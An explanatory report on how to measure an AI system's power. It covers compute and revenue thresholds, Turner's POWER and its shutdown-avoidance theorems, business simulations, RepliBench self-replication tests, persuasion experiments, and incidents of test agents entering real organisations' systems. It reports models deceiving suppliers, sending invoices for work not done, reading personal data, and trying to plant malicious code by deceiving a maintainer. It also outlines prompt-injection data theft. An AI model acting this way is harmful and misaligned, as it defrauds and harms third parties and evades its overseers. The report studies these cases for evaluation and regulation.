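Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The US government issued a rule on 16 November to try to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers will need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is less than a thousandth of the compute at Colossus 2. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting it withdrawn, but his remark suggests that renting abroad had mattered to Chinese companies.

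### Why do laws count compute and revenue?

Like treaties that count warships, AI laws often use inputs, here to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the government never enforced it. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that pass 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue threshold.

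Inputs have practical advantages as measures. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training, and an inspector can check this against chip records and electricity bills. Companies already have to track their revenue, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. A test of what a model can do is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can run it before the model exists, and a developer might train a model to do badly on it.

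As chips improve and companies buy more of them, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the strongest. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If H100s run at 40 percent of that speed in practice, 10,000 of them need about a month to do 10²⁵ operations. All the chips at Colossus 2 would need about six hours at the same efficiency.

A training compute threshold can also miss strong models. A developer can make a better model with a smaller training run, as happened with GPT-5, or train a small model on a stronger one's answers. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they connect it to. A revenue threshold leaves out a well-funded company that has a very capable model but hasn't started selling anything, and a developer that gives away a model used by millions. The strictest duties in the California law apply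 only to developers that pass both thresholds.

Under the EU law, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one, taking account of test results and the number of business users. This requires more judgement than a threshold alone and gives companies more to dispute, but it lets regulators consider what a model can do and how many people rely on it.

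## How is the power of an AI system itself measured?

Training compute and revenue are facts about a developer, so a regulator who worries about what one AI system could do has to measure the system itself. Some researchers count the outcomes within the system's reach, some the money and goods it acquires, and some its tools and skills. A newer approach measures how much choice the people around the system still have.

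### Counting outcomes within reach

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, applies to an agent (anything that chooses actions) in a world with a fixed set of possible states. They represent a goal by a reward function, which gives each state a number. The idea is to draw many reward functions at random, work out how well the agent could do on each if it started from state s and made no mistakes, and average the results:

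POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

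Suppose the agent is in a corridor with k doors, and each door leads to a room it can never leave. The rooms' rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent enters a room with reward r, it collects γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on, which adds up to rγ/(1 − γ). The definition of POWER multiplies this sum by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves r. A perfect agent picks the best room, so its POWER is the average value of the highest of the k rewards.

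All k numbers are below x with probability xᵏ, so the largest is above x with probability 1 − xᵏ. Adding up that probability for every x from 0 to 1 gives the average:

POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

An agent with one door has a POWER of 0.5. Two doors give it 0.67 and nine give it 0.90. Another ninety doors would add only 0.09.

Suppose an agent can choose among ten rooms, and one of them is shutdown. For nine goals in ten, some other room is best. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Developers don't choose rewards this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good ones. They also stress that their theorems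 concern optimal agents, which trained systems rarely are, and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The option with more POWER isn't always the better choice, either. If a long road leads to three towns and a short cut leads to two of them, the long road has the higher POWER (0.75 to 0.67), but the short cut is better for anyone going to either of its two towns. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers, in which the option with more POWER is best for only a third of goals.

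### Skill, goals and other people

The corridor also shows how much the score depends on the agent playing perfectly and on nobody getting in its way:

| Doors | Always picks the best room | Picks the best room half the time, otherwise at random | Always picks at random | Always picks the best room left after a rival locks the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
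| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

An agent that picks at random gets 0.5 on average however many doors it has. A perfect agent with three doors scores 0.75, more than an agent with nine doors that chooses well half the time. Turner and colleagues recognise the problem. They point out that anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say everyone has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version of POWER, based on the best plan the agent knows. Under this version, an agent that can find only three of five rooms scores 0.75 instead of 0.83.

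Another problem is that averaging over goals can hide whether a system can reach a particular outcome. Suppose evaluators are most worried about a system copying itself to an outside server. One system can reach nine outcomes but not that one, and another can reach only two, including that one. The first system has more POWER, 0.90 to 0.67, though only the second can do what the evaluators fear. POWER treats options as fungible, just as resource-based measures treat steel. The ranking also changes with the goals included in the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

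*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that, whatever goals or formula are used to measure it, power can't rank all the options an agent might face. Neither can any other aim that is useful for most goals, so knowing that agents tend to seek power often won't help anyone predict what they will do. The paper argues that such predictions are more reliable when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, an agent that can open every door in a corridor has all the options of an agent that can open only two.

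The other assumption is that the world doesn't react to the agent. If a rival knows what the agent wants and locks the best room first, nine doors are worth only as much as four. Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players. In his version, a player's POWER is the best average result it could get if the other players kept their strategies the same.

Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins $1 if the coins match while the second wins it if they differ. The first player always shows tails and the second always shows heads, so the second wins every time. But either could win every time by playing against the other's habit, so each has a POWER of $1 and the total is $2, twice the prize. If both show heads or tails at random, neither can expect more than 50 cents, and the total is $1. Stavrianos proved that when the prize is fixed, the players'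 POWER adds up to at least the prize, and to exactly the prize only when everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others. An AI system that has a lot of POWER against careless people may therefore have much less once they start paying attention.

Turner later attached a warning to his own copy of Stavrianos's post. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a reward gives a trained model an incentive, because rewards during training change how a model behaves but don't necessarily make it pursue them. The theorems apply to agents that do pursue a reward, so they are weaker evidence about the models that companies train now.

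POWER measures capacity, but it works like a resource-based measure because it rises with the number of options and doesn't specify whom the agent could influence. The multiplayer version is closer to a relational measure because it depends on what specific other players do. Computing it requires knowing their strategies, which is as hard as estimating how Hanoi would respond to a threat.

### Counting what a system acquires

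Money and goods are easier to count. MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a collection of text adventure games in which every scene carries labels for its effects. Its designers define an agent's power as its ability to influence the state of the world. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a later study on steering agents away from unethical choices, they measure it by adding up four quantities over all the scenes of a game and averaging over several games:

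power = average of (watts + money + well-being + social influence)

Watts stand for physical energy, well-being for the agent's influence on how other characters fare, and social influence for changes in anyone's status. The definition is about ability, but the formula records amounts, so a character who could seize the throne but decides not to gets little credit for that ability. The formula also weights the four quantities equally, so the score has the same weighting problem as CINC.

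*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measures models in money alone. It comes from the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In the simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders by email and sets prices, while a second AI agent restocks the machine. A formula determines how many customers buy at each price. The score is the model's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

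Backlund and Petersson mainly wanted to test whether models could stay on task for a long time, but also whether they could acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many dangerous scenarios. They warn that developers who optimise their models for the test may build the ability it is supposed to detect.

The best model in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, made $844. Sonnet's results varied widely. In one run it tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 fee. The average describes what a model earns across runs, but an evaluator worried about danger may care more about the best run, while someone who wants a model to run a shop may care more about the worst.

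Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one that lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, its suppliers may try to cheat the model. The score is now the bank balance alone. In a leaderboard from September 2026, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares how three other models did alone and when they ran competing machines at the same location:

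| | Alone (six runs) | Competing (four games) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less when others could respond, and Grok's lead over Opus disappeared. That lead was probably mostly luck, since the leaderboard's margins of error run from about $1,100 to $2,100. Still, none of Opus 5.5's large advantage on Artificial Analysis's general tests appears here.

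The models earned some of the money dishonestly. Andon Labs reports that Opus invented price histories to get better terms from suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers can sue or stop delivering, so income from cheating simulated ones is weaker evidence of what a model could earn outside the simulation.

A model may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with its ability. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 worked out that it was in a test and recalled the paper that explains how the simulated customers respond to prices. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Its score reflects excessive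 suspicion in a game, and the same model might do better with real customers. Another model that remembered the paper could instead use it to set ideal prices and get a score that overstated its ability.

How a test values holdings also affects the ranking. *AutoVend* (2026), a vending-machine simulation, includes unexpired stock at cost in the score. An agent that ends with $5,000 in cash and $4,000 of stock would score $9,000 there and $5,000 in Vending-Bench 2. In the original Vending-Bench, Sonnet's most valuable run was one in which it kept buying new products and storing them.

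The earnings are a resource, and each run also records the control a system achieved over a simulated market. Real markets seem to be harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Eight of the shops had made between zero and four sales each and had lost between $18 and $503. New shops often lose money at first, so an evaluator would need to compare the AI systems' shops with ones people had started on the same budget.

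### Access and skills

A permission inventory lists what an AI system may use, such as accounts, databases, payment cards and tools, along with any limits and the people who must approve its actions. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents that run seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and talk to customers on Slack. To get a machine restocked, they have to ask Andon Labs, which charges a fee.

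Like a count of warships, an inventory of an agent's permissions is a resource-based measure that an inspector can check in advance. But its entries have no common unit, since a database password can't be added to a $500 spending limit, and counting them is misleading because permissions combine. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, because a stranger can hide instructions in a web page and get the agent to send them the private data. An agent with thirty other permissions but no way to send messages may be safer than one with only these three. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so checking the combinations soon becomes a lot of work.

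The agent must also be able to use its access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench* (2025) to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining money and computers, stealing the model's parameters, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 counting only the hardest versions. It could rent computers from cloud companies, but models struggled to get through identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

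Those scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The score exceeds 50 percent once p is above about 0.07, so a model can pass a task family even if it fails more than nine in ten attempts. That standard is sensible if the model can keep trying unnoticed, but much too generous if its first failure alerts somebody.

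Averaging is also misleading when a model needs several skills in sequence. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three stages and a 10 percent chance of passing the fourth. Its average is 70 percent, but its chance of passing all four is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7 percent. A way around the hard stage would greatly raise that chance. For example, a model that is bad at identity checks might use an account that someone has already opened.

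The institute concluded that the models of early 2025 did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that two newer models succeeded in more than 60 percent of its self-replication tests, but that an attempt was unlikely to work in real-world conditions. Models have improved a good deal since, so current ones would probably score higher.

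Tests like these count skill as a resource, as Baldwin wanted. They would be closer to a relational measure if defenders took part, because whether a copy survives depends on how quickly a cloud company notices it. An inventory also lists only the access an operator meant to give, and agents have sometimes found more.

### Measuring the choices people have left

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person can reach. They take every goal the person might have, estimate the probability that the person would achieve it by trying, and calculate:

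power in bits = log₂ of the sum of (each probability)^ζ

Someone who can reliably achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. The exponent ζ penalises unreliable options. With ζ = 2, four goals that can each be achieved with probability 0.5 give 4 × 0.5² = 1, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while two certain goals give 1 bit. Someone with no influence over which of eight equally likely outcomes occurs has −3 bits, since 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8.

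POWER always rises when an agent gets more options, but Heitzig and Potham's measure can fall, because people make mistakes and too many options confuse them. In their formula, β describes how reliably a person picks the option they want. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is a second parameter. When β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best number is 19, and a person has 0.9 bits of power with two options, 2.4 bits with 19 and 1.5 bits with a hundred.

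They want AI systems to increase this number for everyone affected. When combining several people's power, they give more weight to those who have least. With the settings they chose, taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice outweighs any gain to a person who already has at least one such choice. In a small simulation, a robot shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door and didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

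An evaluator could also use the measure to estimate how much power an AI system has over someone. Suppose a clerk can reach 16 goals without an AI assistant and 64 with one. After a few years she has forgotten the old procedures, and if the assistant stops working she can reach only 4. The assistant has raised her power from 4 bits to 6, but whoever controls it can now cut her power to 2 by shutting it off. That four-bit drop is a relational measure, unlike the system's earnings or permissions, because it describes what the system could do to a particular person.

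In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis examine a similar kind of dependence in teams of AI agents. They warn that training a team only to do its task well can leave one agent able to ruin the result for all the others if it fails or turns hostile, and they propose adding a penalty for concentrated power during training. Heitzig and Potham suggest something comparable for dependence on a single system, which would plan for the possibility that it might one day break down or start working against people.

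Measuring human power this way is difficult because somebody has to estimate all those probabilities. Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI system do this using its own model of the world, but they worry that errors in that model could make it too optimistic about what people can do. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in large and dangerous settings, which they have not done. Their analysis also shows that such a system might mislead people about each other if that helped those people reach more goals. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. A person who wanted to get rid of the system would then be unable to, even though her measured power had gone up.

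## When do an AI system's resources and its actual control come apart?

An AI system with skill, money and access can still achieve little if it uses them badly or someone refuses to cooperate. A system can also change what people do with almost no resources. Evidence of both has built up since 2025. Even a system's measured capability depends on the software around it, as one model's test scores show.

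### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games without instructions, so players have to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other.

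A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, so that Astra can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before acting.

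| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. Spending did not reliably predict the score either. The best adapter run cost $18,817, while the most expensive run overall cost $49,791 and scored 35.2 percent.

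Anyone who ignores the harness can badly misjudge a model's lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra led by 55 points, not 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had already tripled Sol's scores in July. Tripling 7.8 gives only about 23, though, so the newer model mattered as well.

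The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. ShellBench tests agents on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *ИИ-агенты не выполнили более трети попыток повседневных задач*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in another, Claude Code. Overall, the choice of model still mattered more than the choice of harness, though the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones.

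### Is a harness like force employment?

The comparison with Biddle's force employment seems apt because in both cases the same resources produce very different results depending on how people use them. The effects also interact in a similar way. Biddle found that good tactics matter more as weapons become more lethal, and in ARC Prize's tests extra reasoning helped a lot with one harness and hardly at all with the other. Nobody can say how much of Astra's 99.9 percent is due to the model and how much to the harness.

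But an army may need years to learn the modern system, and many never do. A harness is software, so anyone with a copy can install it in an afternoon. An evaluator can't assume that people will keep using a model with a poor harness, the way a military planner can reasonably assume that a badly trained enemy army will still be badly trained next month. A low score with a basic harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. Astra can also build some of the missing tools itself. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it made a route planner for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols.

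Force employment is also mostly a response to an opponent. Soldiers spread out and hide because someone is trying to kill them, while the ARC games have fixed rules and no opponent. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves is more like giving an army maps and radios than teaching it to hide. Keeping the reasoning probably helps in contests with people too, but the games can't show how much. They also can't show whether Astra can control anyone, because they include no one who could refuse.

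### More code, but not more users

Software developers who use AI write far more code, but much of the gain disappears before it reaches anybody. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to see when each developer first adopted an AI tool, then compared that developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

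Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. By then developers were writing about 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, since people still review changes and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what that implies:

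releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and review both start at 1, so do releases. Doubling the code raises releases to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises them to 1.26. Even unlimited code would not raise them above 1.26 unless people reviewed more.

Users are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

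The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger. Developers also choose when to adopt a tool, and some may adopt one just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A gain for adopters can also look small across all developers. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, but this raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The study used a different method and probably covered older tools, so the two results don't conflict.

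### Businesses that lose money

The profits on Vending-Bench 2 came from simulated customers, and AI systems have done much worse with real ones. By the latest count, all fifteen shops in Andon Labs' real-money contest had lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The five that ranked highest by profit had sold nothing.

In another test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each model got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Measuring success by invoices sent would have greatly overstated how well that model did.

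Andon Labs has also let an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manage a real shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna had $100,000, a debit card and three employees. The shop has lost a large part of the money, though reports disagree about how much. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 after five months. Rent over those five months, at $7,500 a month, was nearly twice that. Luna priced a $25 book at $48.

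Luna's control over its staff is harder to judge. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. One employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna resembles Dahl's chameleon, since a manager who always agrees with the staff will seem to have their full cooperation.

Later, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* presents this as Luna firing someone, but it also reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote, and that Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Andon Labs, which was the worker's legal employer, then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal. If Andon Labs would have dismissed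 the worker anyway, Luna's power over the outcome was close to zero in Dahl's terms. The decision is better evidence of what Andon Labs was willing to delegate than of Luna's power.

### Persuasion through a chat window

Persuasion is the opposite case, because a system needs few resources of its own to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Other participants chatted about something non-political, which provided the baseline that Dahl's measure requires and that historians can only guess.

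| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

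In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI had no budget, staff or authority over anyone, and it was permitted to do little more than send text. A resource-based measure of the system would therefore have rated it near the bottom, although the companies that trained the models had a great deal of compute. But the AI was fast, writing 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

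The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, which is also evidence for measuring resources, provided that the resource fits the purpose. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. A regulator who wanted to rate persuasive power could learn more from checkable claims per conversation than from training compute.

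Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's advantage in raising donations had also disappeared. Even if the 1.9 points lasted, a campaign that got 2 percent of voters to have such a conversation would move average opinion across the electorate by only 0.04 points. Repeated conversations might do more, but the experiments didn't test that. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not hold for people who would never start such a conversation.

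A campaign that uses AI chooses what to argue for, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that the developer can decide which positions its models will support. If every campaign used the same few models, the developers could have more influence than any campaign.

### Agents that reached other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly gained access to computers unrelated to their tests. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed four Australian government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. They wrote files to one that held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI found no sign that they had accessed anyone's medical records. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three companies. In October,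 India's cybersecurity agency said that agents from several developers had read personal data and confidential business records at Indian organisations.

An inventory of permissions would not have shown any of this. But the agents' control was narrow. Reading a confidential record counts as achieved control over that record, because it would not otherwise have happened, but it doesn't show that an agent could make the organisation do anything. Sullivan's distinction between war aims applies here too, since an agent can copy a file without anyone's consent but needs a person's agreement to change what that person does.

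The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a case in which an agent needed a person's agreement. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent had access to the project and could contact the maintainer, but it never got control of the code.

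Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases this was because people were alert, not because a technical barrier stopped the agents. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the next maintainer would also refuse.

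### Four tasks compared

The same system can be strong at one of these tasks and weak at another, because each depends on different resources and on different people's consent.

| Task | Resources that matter | Who can refuse | What would count as control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade a voter | Speed, facts, a way to reach the voter | The voter; the platform that carries the messages | A vote the person would not otherwise have cast |
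| Earn money | A budget, a payment account, trading skill | Customers, suppliers, banks | Profit after all costs, above what the same money would have earned without the system |
| Enter a network | Technical skill, internet access | Often nobody at the time; security staff, if they notice | Over data: reading or changing it. Over the organisation: its staff acting differently as a result |
| Direct a company | Authority to hire, pay and sign contracts | Owners, employees, courts | Decisions that take effect and that the owners would not have made themselves |

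Luna had more money than any other system described here, and its owners gave it legal help, but it ran at a loss and needed prompting to apply its own rules. The persuasive chatbots had no money or staff, yet they beat world champions. An average across the four tasks would hide both facts, and POWER hides similar differences when it averages over an agent's possible goals.

Control depends least on consent when the task is entering a network, so skill and access predict it better there than in the other three tasks. For those, an evaluator also has to study the people who can refuse. Those people can become less likely to refuse over time. A shop owner who reviews an AI manager's first fifty decisions and finds nothing wrong may stop reading the later ones, and the system would then have more control with the same budget and permissions.

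### The case for counting inputs anyway

Inputs can be seen before any harm occurs, but outcomes may be discovered late or not at all. At AISI, the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed them on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it was running the test and had its own monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), none of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions themselves. They found out because AI companies chose to report the intrusions. A rating based on known incidents would therefore make a company that reported its incidents look more dangerous than one that kept quiet.

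AISI responded to its own incident partly by restricting an input, internet access. Staff must now justify giving agents access in these tests, where it used to be the default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

An input threshold can be useful even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 systems, five of which could do serious damage, and a compute threshold flags 20, including four of the five. Sixteen of the 20 warnings are false. But if testing a system costs $1 million, and finding a dangerous one prevents $100 million of damage on average, testing all 20 costs $20 million and prevents $400 million of damage.

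The threshold also failed to flag one dangerous system, and such misses can become more common without any change in the input. If a better harness made three of the 80 unflagged systems dangerous, the threshold would miss four of eight dangerous systems instead of one of five, although nobody had trained a new model. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 shows that this could happen quickly. The persuasion results suggest a similar problem, since a chatbot that causes no concern in a hundred conversations could have a large effect over ten million.

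False warnings cause problems too. Testers are scarce, and regulators who rated systems by budget and authority would give Luna more attention than the chatbots. Companies might also keep a harmless system's budget small just to stay below a limit.

Counting inputs is therefore more useful for choosing which systems to test than for measuring their power. Regulators would have to count the harness, the system's access and the number of people it talks to, as well as compute, and recheck these inputs whenever they changed. That would be demanding, because an operator can give an agent internet access in a minute, whereas a data centre takes many months to build.
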